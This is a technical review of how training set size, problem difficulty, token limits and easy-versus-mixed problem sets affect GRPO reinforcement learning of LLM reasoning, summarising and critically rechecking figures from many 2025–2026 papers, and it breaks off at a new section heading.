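Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of dataset sizes across models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They first discarded every problem that the model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, then drew from the rest at random, in equal numbers from each level of difficulty. Even a set of eight therefore held only problems that the model could sometimes solve.

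Every run had 496 updates of 64 problems each, for a total of 31,744 problem visits. That is 3,968 visits per problem in a set of 8 and about 15 in a set of 2,048. The team defined the saturation step as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. They then measured how much test accuracy rose up to that step, how much it rose afterwards, and how far the run on the largest set was ahead of the eight-problem run at that step.

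| Training domain and test | Model | Saturation step | Gain up to saturation | Further gain | Lead of the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
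| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Graphs, Quantum Lock | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 | −1.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

The gains are in percentage points and come from training on eight problems. The last column averages several tests from the training domain. The largest graph-puzzle sets had 882 problems for Qwen and 256 for Llama. The figures are not perfectly consistent. For example, the paper's appendix gives Qwen2.5-1.5B a MATH500 gain of 42.6 points, not 32.1.

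In mathematics and science, the Qwen models did almost as well with 8 training problems as with 2,048. The Llama models reached their highest training reward within about 60 steps and improved little or not at all after that. They needed at least 512 training problems to do meaningfully better on new problems. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen's performance also depended on the number of training problems. The number of problems a model needs therefore depends more on how well the model matches the domain than on its family.

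The last column shows little of this. Llama's largest set had no lead in mathematics, but that was measured at step 55, when the model had been through the 2,048 problems less than twice. The benefit of a larger set comes later, because training on it keeps improving the model after training on the eight problems no longer does.

Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's early saturation to memorization. They had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each correct answer supported the final result, and in mathematics Llama's reasoning did so much less often than Qwen's. To test this explanation, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems before RL fine-tuning. The model then improved from RL on eight problems if it had learned to imitate full written reasoning, but not if it had learned only the final solutions. An extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining increased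 the gain, but only in combination with the written reasoning.

### Selecting problems instead of adding them

An earlier claim was more modest. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from MATH and tracked the reward on each one over the course of training. They then scored each problem by how closely its reward followed the average over all problems:

score = 1 − Σ(problem's reward − average reward)² / Σ(1 − average reward)²

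Both sums run over the passes through the data. A problem whose reward matches the average in every pass scores 1, and one that the model always solves scores 0. The team kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. That copy averaged 58.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 57.0% for one trained on the full set, 49.4% for one trained on 1,389 random problems and 40.5% for the untrained model. As with the one-problem result, selecting the problems required a complete training run on the full set first.

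The poor result for the random problems is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Training on them brought the model to 66.0% on MATH500, whereas Wang and colleagues reached 76.0% with the same model and only 16 random problems. The LIMR runs used a different update rule, PPO, an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward. Wang and colleagues also reported the score of their best checkpoint. If each LIMR run made the same number of passes over its data, the run on the random subset also made only a sixth as many updates as the run on the full set. Differences in training recipe can evidently matter more than a nearly hundredfold difference in the number of problems.

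Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, used the LIMR score to pick single problems for training the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 20.4% across their mathematics tests before fine-tuning, 37.2% after training on the full MATH set and 38.0% after training on the LIMR subset. Six of the seven single problems brought it to between 36.3% and 38.8%, while the seventh, from geometry, lowered it to 15.5%. Most of the single problems also beat both larger sets on the average over mathematics, the sciences and other subjects. The best result on that average, 30.8%, came from a specially written problem about breaking the bonds in a strand of DNA, compared with 25.0% for the LIMR subset.

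## Why does a problem's difficulty affect how much a model learns from it?

GRPO learns only from informative groups, so a problem's pass rate p determines how often the model learns from it, how large the resulting update is, and how much the update raises p. All three peak at a pass rate of one half. Difficulty also matters because hard problems need long answers, which a token limit may cut off.

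### How often a group is informative

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and the trainer samples G answers independently. All G are right with probability p^G, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. A group can be unanimous in no other way, so

chance of an informative group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the first power is negligible and the second is 0.9^8 = 0.43, which leaves 57%.

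| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 75% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 59% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

A problem that the model solves 90% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 10% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to be informative in both cases, but they require more answers. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, one group of 16 answers is informative 56% of the time, while four groups of 4 use the same number of answers and give 0.74 informative groups on average.

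*DRIFT* (2026), a training method that treats problems differently according to their difficulty, uses this formula to define medium-difficulty problems as those for which at least 80% of groups are expected to be mixed. With G = 8, that means a pass rate between about 0.18 and 0.82.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math collection, using the pass rates from Llama-3.1-8B's 64 attempts at each problem. They found that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous, as would 17% of groups of 64. They treat 11.2% of the problems as producing only unanimous groups at any size, because the model solved them in none or all of its 64 attempts. That figure is probably too high, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more often than not.

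### How fast the pass rate rises

The reward for one answer is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The last form shows why the variance peaks at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and to about 0.05 at p = 0.05.

The spread of the rewards also sets the size of the update. Bay and Yearick proved that when k of the G answers are right, the GRPO update for that problem is

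update = √(k(G − k))/G × (average push towards the right answers − average push towards the wrong ones)

where the push towards an answer is the parameter change that makes it more likely. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 8, it is 0.50 with four right answers and 0.33 with one. An update from a group with a single success is therefore about two thirds the size of one from an even split, other things being equal. Dr. GRPO squares the factor, which reduces the ratio to 44%. Under GRPO, then, a hard problem loses more from the rarity of its informative groups than from the size of its updates.

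Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a speed of improvement. In their simplest model, a single adjustable number z controls the pass rate of one problem, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With large groups, the average GRPO update changes z in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation again. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

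speed of improvement ∝ [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The speed peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to 77% of that peak at p = 0.3, 22% at p = 0.1, 8% at p = 0.05 and under 1% at p = 0.01. According to their solution of the equation, a problem's success rate takes about a third longer to climb from 1% to 10% than from 10% to 90%. A success rate of exactly 0 or 1 never changes.

The law describes training on a single problem in isolation. In a real model, all problems share the same parameters, so training on one can raise the pass rate on another, and the model may learn to solve a problem whose pass rate starts at zero. Rad and colleagues' experiments mainly tested a different prediction, about checkers that sometimes reward wrong answers. The exponent of 3/2 is therefore a result about a simplified model, though the slowdown at both ends of the pass-rate range also follows from the informative-group formula.

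### Why a predicted pass rate of one half can mislead

A trainer who wants informative groups could predict each problem's pass rate and choose problems near 0.5. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, argue that this can go wrong, because a predictor cannot tell every problem apart. Its prediction is an average over problems that look alike to it. If m is the average pass rate of those problems and v is the variance of their pass rates, then

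average reward variance = m(1 − m) − v

Reward variance can be low even when the average pass rate, m, is 0.5. If half of the problems are impossible for the model and half are trivial, the variance of pass rates across problems, v, is 0.25. All attempts at the same problem then get the same reward, so the reward variance within each problem is zero. If half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.1 and half have 0.9, m is still 0.5, but the reward variance within each problem is 0.09, the same as for a problem with a pass rate of 0.1.

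Their method uses a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to directly estimate the standard deviation of the rewards that each of eight candidate problems would produce. The trainer usually picks the problem with the highest estimate, but one time in five it picks at random, so that the predictor also gets training examples from problems with lower estimates. After each group, the actual standard deviation becomes a training example for the predictor.

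Mahrooghi and colleagues compared this with plain GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), an earlier method that targets problems with a predicted pass rate of one half. All three methods took their problems from OpenMathReasoning, a set of more than 3 million, and used eight GPUs. Methods with a predictor ran it on one of the eight. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 held-out problems.

| Model | Plain GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Fewer steps to match plain GRPO |
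|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

The gains are 3 to 4 points, and in the one case with repeated runs, the gain is larger than chance would explain. Over four seeds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain GRPO averaged 40.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6, and Goldilocks averaged 44.5% with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, PCL kept the average training reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did but still produced more unanimous groups, as expected from the argument.

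On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks beat plain GRPO for all five models, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. Training on Polaris repeats each problem more often, and for Qwen2.5-7B a method that keeps a record of each problem's past results beat Goldilocks by 3 points. All of this evidence comes from math problems with right-or-wrong rewards and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Long answers and token limits

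The trainer limits the length of each answer, and the checker fails an answer that stops before its final result. For learning, p is therefore the chance that an answer is right and fits within the limit. Suppose a model would solve a problem 30% of the time with no length limit, but two thirds of its right answers exceed the limit. Its pass rate is then 10%, and with groups of 8 the share of informative groups drops from 94% to 57%.

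A limit on response length affects hard problems most. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a study of shortening models' reasoning, correct answers took roughly 2,300 tokens for easy problems and 7,400 for hard ones. A limit of 4,000 tokens would leave most correct answers to the easy problems intact but cut off many to the hard ones, making those problems look impossible.

A token limit that every answer exceeds removes the training signal entirely. *What Broke & Why* describes training on Countdown, a number puzzle, with a limit of 256 tokens. Every answer ran over, so all the answers in each group failed and the reward stayed flat. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of the answers ran over, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3.

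Milder truncation is common. In *PAEC* (2026), a method that adjusts how randomly a model samples during training, a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of the answers at first and few later on. The training update itself may cause part of this drop. A cut-off answer in a group with some correct answers gets a negative advantage, which lowers the probability of every step in it, including the correct steps, so training favors shorter answers.

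*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, tries to limit this damage. One leaves cut-off answers out of the update. The other subtracts a penalty from the reward, starting at a safe length and growing steadily up to the limit. Neither gives the model credit for a long solution to a hard problem that would have been right if finished. Bauer and colleagues' counting reward deducts for extra reasoning steps, so a correct answer to a long puzzle can even earn less than a correct answer to a short one.

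Truncation can also distort test scores. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised training on a model's own correct answers. The GRPO models wrote longer answers, and on unfamiliar problems 20 to 55% of their answers hit the 4,352-token limit. The comparison on those problems is therefore weak evidence of which method taught the model more, and the paper draws no conclusion from it.

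### Difficulty labels from a few samples

The formulas above use the true pass rate, which can only be estimated from sampled answers. With 8 answers, the estimate can only be 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% has no successes in 8 tries 43% of the time, and then it looks the same as an impossible problem. The typical error of its estimated pass rate, √(p(1 − p)/8), is about 11 percentage points, which is more than the pass rate itself.

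These errors matter when researchers draw conclusions about individual problems. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They called a problem unlearnable if the model earned some reward on it during training but its final pass rate, estimated from 32 answers, was still below 10%. They kept only problems that met this definition in all three training runs. These made up 30% of the hard problems for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 22% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen2.5-3B.

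A lack of informative groups does not fully explain why a model learns less from some problems. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem and reused earlier right answers where necessary, so that every group had exactly one right answer and seven wrong ones. The unlearnable problems still lagged behind the learnable ones, and training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 did not close the gap.

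In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 1,023 problems and five seeds. They found that the model does improve on the unlearnable problems, but slowly. Its average reward on them rose by 3.3 percentage points per 100 updates, compared with 11.0 on the learnable problems and 36.7 on the easy ones.

The labels were less reliable than the effect. Chakma and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem twice from the same saved model and each time listed the problems that fell below the 10% threshold. Of the problems on at least one list, 80% were on both. The overlap was 75% for two models trained with different seeds, so most of the apparent disagreement between training runs was sampling error.

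Requiring a problem to get the same label in every run does not solve this issue. The rule of Chen and colleagues also drops any problem that earned no reward in at least one run. With five runs, it kept 74 of 292 hard candidates, while a rule that dropped a problem only if it earned no reward in all five runs kept 228. As the number of runs grows, the strict rule keeps only problems with pass rates near zero, then drops those too because they earn no reward. More than half of the 218 problems it excluded for lack of reward were solvable, since the model got them right at least once in 128 later tries.

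For a given number of answers per problem, Chakma and colleagues predicted how well two lists would agree:

| Answers per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 73% |
| about 40 | 80% |
| 128 | 88% |
| 242 | 90% |

They fixed the prediction for 40 answers before collecting the data, and the measured agreement was 84.5%, slightly better than the forecast. The 242 figure extrapolates beyond their data, and they advise against relying on it without measuring. The numbers also depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so another model or dataset needs its own calculation. They generally advise pooling all the answers into one estimate. A single estimate from 128 answers gave the same result on repetition 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule requiring four separate estimates from 32 answers each to agree.

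The mechanism described above explains part of the slow learning. With groups of 8, 68% of groups from the unlearnable problems were unanimous, compared with 53% from the learnable problems and 21% from the easy ones. But 22% of the unlearnable problems gave informative groups at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. The three-halves law predicts some of this, because at a lower pass rate the same update raises p by less. Chen and colleagues point instead to flawed internal representations, since updates from these problems have little in common with updates from the rest. When Chakma and colleagues compared problems with equal numbers of right answers, about half of the difference between updates disappeared.

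### A strong signal does not guarantee a better test score

GRPO gives its largest advantage to a lone correct answer, which may be luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that when one answer in 8 is right, it gets an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 whether the model reasoned well or guessed. Guesses are more likely on hard problems. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model had to find the volume of a solid. It treated the solid as a flat square, divided an area by 8 and got 32. The checker accepted this answer, so training reinforced the whole argument.

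Learning one problem may also do little for others. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write similar problems and simpler subproblems for each unlearnable problem. The model being trained learned the subproblems easily but hardly improved on the originals. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, training accuracy kept rising after test accuracy had levelled off. By the end of that run, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts, up from 16%.

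*The Halt Vector* tested a reward for short answers. With the same length target for every problem, the reward gave no usable signal on about 52% of problems. Fitting the target to each problem reduced that to about 1%, but the shared target still did better in training than every version of the fitted one.

Chakma and colleagues tested how much losing informative groups lowers a model's score. Removing 218 problems labelled hard from the training set eliminated an estimated 5% of informative groups, and removing 404 eliminated an estimated 28%, yet the two resulting models differed by only 0.25 points on 500 held-out problems and 0.01 points on another 2,000. Removing 404 random problems eliminated an estimated 40% and lowered the score by about 0.6 points compared with training on the full set.

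These differences are small partly because of the training method. For each update, the trainer kept sampling until it had 32 informative groups, so every run had about the same amount of signal and the removals only changed which problems supplied it. A trainer that draws a fixed number of problems per step would instead lose the signal. The experiment could also miss effects smaller than about half a point.

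## Does a mix of easy and hard problems beat easy problems alone?

A mixed set beats an easy-only set in most direct comparisons, usually by a few percentage points, but many of these comparisons also change the number of training problems. Bauer and colleagues claim the largest advantage, reporting that mixed sets are up to five times as sample-efficient as easy ones. That figure depends on two of the 18 models they trained. Across their full results, mixed sets beat easy-only sets of the same size in four of nine comparisons.

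### Three kinds of generated puzzle

Bauer and colleagues wrote programs that generate puzzles with their correct answers, and made more than 1,500 puzzles of each kind. In a counting puzzle, the solver filters or transforms a range of whole numbers in up to seven steps and gives a result, such as how many even numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 (the answer is 16). In a graph puzzle, the solver gets the nodes and edges of a network with 5 to 25 nodes and might have to find the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. In a spatial puzzle, the solver follows a board and the particles on it as they move and turn, then works out where something is or which way it faces.

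The easy, medium and hard labels are noisy because they are based on one answer from each of ten models. A puzzle that every model had a 60% chance of solving would belong in the medium tier, but 38% of the time seven or more models would solve it, which would put it in the easy tier. Chakma and colleagues found similar instability in labels based on a single model's answers.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B using GRPO and a LoRA adapter. They trained a separate model for each combination of puzzle type (counting, graph or spatial), training mix (easy-only or mixed) and training set size (100, 200 or 500 problems). During training, the model wrote eight answers to each counting or graph problem and five to each spatial problem, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. All runs on the same puzzle type had the same number of steps. The researchers tested each model's most probable answers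 on unseen puzzles of the same type from all three difficulty tiers, using 500 puzzles for graphs and 200 for the others.

### The results

The table gives test accuracy in percent, before training and after training on sets of each size.

| Puzzles | Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy-only | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
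| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs | Easy-only | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial | Easy-only | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Training helped 16 of the 18 models. Mixed sets beat easy sets of the same size on counting with 100 and 200 problems and on spatial puzzles with 100 and 500. Easy sets did better in the other five comparisons, including all three on graphs. Mixed sets lead by 1.9 points on average across the nine comparisons, but without the 100-problem counting comparison, easy sets lead by 0.7 points.

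How well models trained on easy puzzles did on harder ones also depended on the kind of puzzle. In counting, they did well on easy test questions and poorly on the rest, while models trained on a mix performed more evenly across difficulty levels. In spatial reasoning, the two kinds of training generalized about equally well. On graph puzzles, neither did well beyond the easy test questions.

### Where the factor of five comes from

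The claim that mixed problems are five times as sample-efficient as easy ones comes from the counting task, where training on 100 mixed problems or 500 easy ones gave the same score, 44.2%. Five is the largest ratio the experiment could have produced, since it used only sets of 100, 200 and 500 problems. It is also fragile, because the model trained on 200 easy problems scored 40.0%, and about eight more correct answers on the 200-question test would have reduced the ratio to two.

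The same method gives different results elsewhere in the table. In counting, 200 easy problems beat 500 mixed ones, 40.0% to 35.5%. On graphs, 100 easy problems came within a point of 500 mixed ones, 33.3% to 34.0%, which would make easy problems almost five times as efficient. In spatial reasoning, 100 mixed problems beat 500 easy ones by 3.5 points but tied with 200 easy ones.

The counting results also appear in two versions. The models trained on 100, 200 and 500 mixed problems score 50.0%, 50.5% and 40.0% in the paper's text, but 44.2%, 43.4% and 35.5% in its table. A 200-question test with one answer per question can only give multiples of 0.5%, which fits the figures in the text but not all of those in the table, so the two sets probably come from different calculations. The tie between 100 mixed problems and 500 easy ones, which is the basis for the factor of five, roughly holds on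 average test reward too, at 0.478 and 0.461.

The conference abstract by Bauer and colleagues states that mixed training "offers the greatest benefits" when data is scarce. The full paper states more cautiously that it "is associated with the greatest benefits". Both versions report the factor of five.

### The run that collapsed

The 100-problem comparison is lopsided because the model trained on 100 easy counting puzzles ended at 21.9%, 9.4 points below the untrained model. Its reward on held-out easy puzzles peaked at 0.89 at step 150 and fell to 0.59 by step 300. Over the same steps, the size of its gradient (the vector that sets the direction of each update) spiked to more than 850 times its usual value. Bauer and colleagues found that the part of the reward for correctness had fallen sharply, while the part for answer format had not.

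They suggest that the minimum for stable training is between 100 and 200 easy problems, and that mixing difficulties can substitute for a larger set, since the run on 100 mixed problems stayed stable. The other puzzle families give this little support. In spatial reasoning, the model saw each of 100 easy problems about 40 times, compared with 24 in counting, and still improved from 26.1% to 49.9%. Repeating a few easy problems does not reliably cause a collapse, so a second counting run with another seed might have avoided it.

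The gradient spikes may be a symptom rather than the cause, because the trainer clipped gradients to a fixed maximum length. A gradient 850 times the usual size therefore could not produce an update 850 times as large.

The counting reward's deduction for extra reasoning steps may have contributed. Suppose all eight answers to an easy puzzle are right, but one takes seven steps and earns 0.9 while the others earn 1.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the difference, so the longer answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone wrong answer among seven right ones. As a model masters its easy puzzles, more of its training therefore pushes it towards shorter answers. A mixed set still contains puzzles that the model sometimes gets wrong, so more of the updates depend on correctness. This would fit the difference between the two runs, but the experiment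 did not test it.

### Unfinished answers in the graph puzzles

On graph puzzles, easy sets beat mixed sets mainly because the model often failed to finish its answers. The mixed sets had larger graphs, averaging 14.9 nodes compared with 12.6 in the easy sets. Larger graphs need longer answers, and the token limit cuts off many of those answers. The checker could not extract an answer from 59 to 65% of responses in easy-only training and from 67 to 73% in mixed training.

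A right answer in the proper format earned a reward of 1.1, a wrong one in the proper format earned 0.1, and an unstructured or overlong response earned −0.2. When a group contained no right answers, the model could therefore learn to stop in time, but not how to solve the puzzle.

The graph results therefore provide little evidence about whether models learn more from easy or hard reasoning problems. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that the token limit hides any effect of the training mix here. A higher limit might reverse the result, since the mixed sets lost the most answers to the current one.

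### What the fixed number of steps does

Every counting run had 300 steps, so the model trained on each problem about 24 times in a set of 100 but only 4.8 times in a set of 500. It generated eight answers each time, or about 190 attempts at each problem in the smallest set and 38 in the largest.

In mixed sets of every size, about a third of all visits went to each difficulty tier. The model trained on 500 mixed counting problems therefore got about as much practice on hard problems as the one trained on 100, but spread over five times as many of them. It scored 8.7 points lower. Bauer and colleagues think the larger set needed more training, because validation reward was still rising at step 300. Giving each of the 500 problems 24 visits would take 1,500 steps, which no run tested.

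Undertraining is plausible, but other results make it less certain. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they varied the number of visits per problem from 1 to 25, although they used larger models and mathematics problems. The easy-only counting sets, unlike the mixed ones, improved with size despite the same drop in visits per problem. In their slides, Bauer and colleagues instead write that "over-mixing can hurt under fixed step budget". But the proportions of easy, medium and hard problems were the same at every size, so the decline can't come from a harder mix.

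### What else differs between easy and mixed sets

The puzzle generators change several properties at once as difficulty rises. Harder graph puzzles can have more nodes and denser connections, harder counting puzzles use different operations and more steps, and harder spatial puzzles have more moves and different types of question. Bauer and colleagues warn against attributing the difference between easy and mixed sets to any single property.

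In spatial reasoning, the mixed sets may have contained more questions about which way one object faces relative to another, and the mixed-trained models improved most on those questions. Part of their advantage may therefore come from practice on that question type rather than from a range of difficulties. The test's mix of difficulty tiers also favors the mixed sets.

Each configuration was run only once, so it is unclear how much of each difference is due to chance. The researchers argue that the advantage of mixing easy and hard problems appears separately in counting and spatial reasoning, which have different rewards. That holds for the smallest training sets, but the advantage reverses at 500 problems in counting and at 200 in spatial reasoning. They present the findings as hypotheses, limited to one 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA on generated puzzles.

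### Agents that shop, search and play games

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, made the same comparison on five sets of tasks that take several turns: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a text game (TextCraft), doing household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and moving through a grid (BabyAI). They split each set into an easy half and a hard half, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over eight attempts at each task, then trained that model and its 3-billion-parameter version with GRPO. The table shows the average score on the easy and hard test tasks combined.

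| Environment | 3B untrained | 3B easy | 3B mixed | 7B untrained | 7B easy | 7B mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.3 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 28.6 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| SearchQA | 23.7 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 31.2 | 40.5 | 46.1 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 33.6 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 26.6 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| BabyAI | 61.6 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 87.2 | 88.8 |

Mixed training outscores easy-only training in eight of the ten comparisons, with an average lead of about 3 points. Three of the 7-billion-parameter model's overall scores for mixed training do not match the paper's separate scores for easy and hard tasks. In ALFWorld, for example, the model scores 97.7 on easy tasks and 97.2 on hard ones, so its overall score cannot be the reported 92.0. Recalculating from the separate scores gives 97.3 for ALFWorld, 76.8 for TextCraft and 86.7 for BabyAI, and mixed training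 then leads in seven of the ten comparisons. Both models still do better with mixed training in WebShop, SearchQA and ALFWorld, the environments with the most training and test tasks.

These mixed sets contain the easy half plus the hard half, so they have about twice as many tasks as the easy sets. WebShop has 2,104 easy tasks out of 3,930, and TextCraft has 235 out of 444. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of adding hard tasks to the easy ones, not of replacing some easy tasks with hard ones. Trainers often have to decide whether to add hard tasks, but the comparison doesn't measure sample efficiency.

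Training on easy tasks alone produced most of the improvement that mixed training did. In WebShop, training on the easy half raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, and training on both halves raised it to 81.9. Much of the initial difficulty in such an environment is probably in using the website correctly, which easy tasks can teach. In SearchQA, easy training raised the score on hard tasks only from 10.4 to 21.1, and mixed training raised it to 26.6. Adding hard tasks did not generally hurt performance on easy ones, and mixed training scored higher on them than easy training in seven of ten cases.

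### Mathematics and charts

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares GRPO on the full MATH training set with GRPO on only the problems the model found easy, judged by eight attempts at each. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.6% over five mathematics tests after training on the full set and 33.6% after training on the easy problems. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 46.7% and 43.0%. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, the two averages were 0.01 points apart, and both were below the model's average before GRPO.

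The two clear gaps are less reliable than they look, because the average gives the 30 problems of AIME 2024 as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500. One AIME answer moves the average by 0.67 points, and three such answers account for 2.0 of the 3.7 points between the two 7-billion-parameter models. On MATH-500, training on the full set led by only 0.6 points with the larger model and 2.4 with the smaller.

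Two other comparisons suggest that training on easy mathematics problems helps a model solve slightly harder ones, but not much harder ones. *OMEGA* (2025) tests models on generated problems at several levels of complexity. Training on levels 1 and 2 improved performance on level 3, but the gains levelled off as complexity rose. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares five models, each trained on one difficulty level and tested on an equal number of problems from every level. Models trained on easy levels did not generalize to harder ones, while models trained on the hardest levels could solve easy problems.

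A model can also learn easy tasks without improving elsewhere. In *Chart-RL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about charts, training accuracy on an easy-only set quickly reached about 90% and then stalled. The trained model scored 34.8 and 36.0 on two outside benchmarks, a loss of about 0.4 points on each. So small a loss is better described as no useful effect, although the paper calls it a degradation.

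### The same number of tasks, spread differently

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training tasks constant and varied two kinds of difficulty separately. They generated short stories in which people own, lend, sell and break objects. Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, from 1 to 10. Complexity, on a scale of 1 to 6, sets how many other people and objects appear as distractions. This gives 60 combinations of depth and complexity.

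The researchers trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on the easiest cells of the grid, with depth up to 4 and complexity up to 2, so they knew what it had seen. They then continued training with GRPO on 220,000 tasks, distributed over the grid in 15 ways. Training on the easiest cells again was generally among the weaker choices.

The strongest evidence for mixing comes from a training distribution called Shallow-Mix. It covers deep stories with few distractions and shallow stories with many, but none that are hard in both ways. A model trained on it was 5.5 points more accurate over the whole grid than one trained only on shallow stories of every complexity, and 7.2 points more accurate than one trained only on simple stories of every depth. These gains came from questions that require following events forward, for example to find an object's current owner. On questions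 about a missing event, the difference was too small to distinguish from sampling error in the test.

A training set also needs to keep its easy problems. One distribution left out only the easiest cells, which the model had learned before GRPO. After training on it, the share of missing-event questions from those cells that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts fell by 17.9 percentage points, so training on harder problems did not preserve this easier skill.

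Zhu and colleagues ran each distribution only once, and their error estimates account only for the choice of test questions. They advise against ranking distributions by gaps of a few points. The model is tiny and was pretrained only on these stories. Still, one objection to the agent results doesn't apply here, because the broader sets had no more tasks than the narrower ones.

Mixing can also limit progress on the hard problems. *POPE* (2026) compares training on 256 hard problems with training on the same 256 plus 256 easy ones. With the easy problems added, the share of hard problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose faster at first but levelled off lower than with hard problems alone. If both runs had the same number of visits, the mixed run spent about half of them on easy problems, which did little to help with the hard ones.

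## Do the hardest problems help or hurt a small model?

Hard problems help a model that sometimes solves them, but they do little for a model that almost never does, and may slightly harm it. Two studies seem to disagree about this, but they define "hard" differently. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) found that small models did as well or better when they trained without the hard problems. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) found that the hardest tenth of a dataset gave the largest gains, but many of its hard problems came from GSM8K, all of which *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* classes as easy.

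### Training without the hard problems

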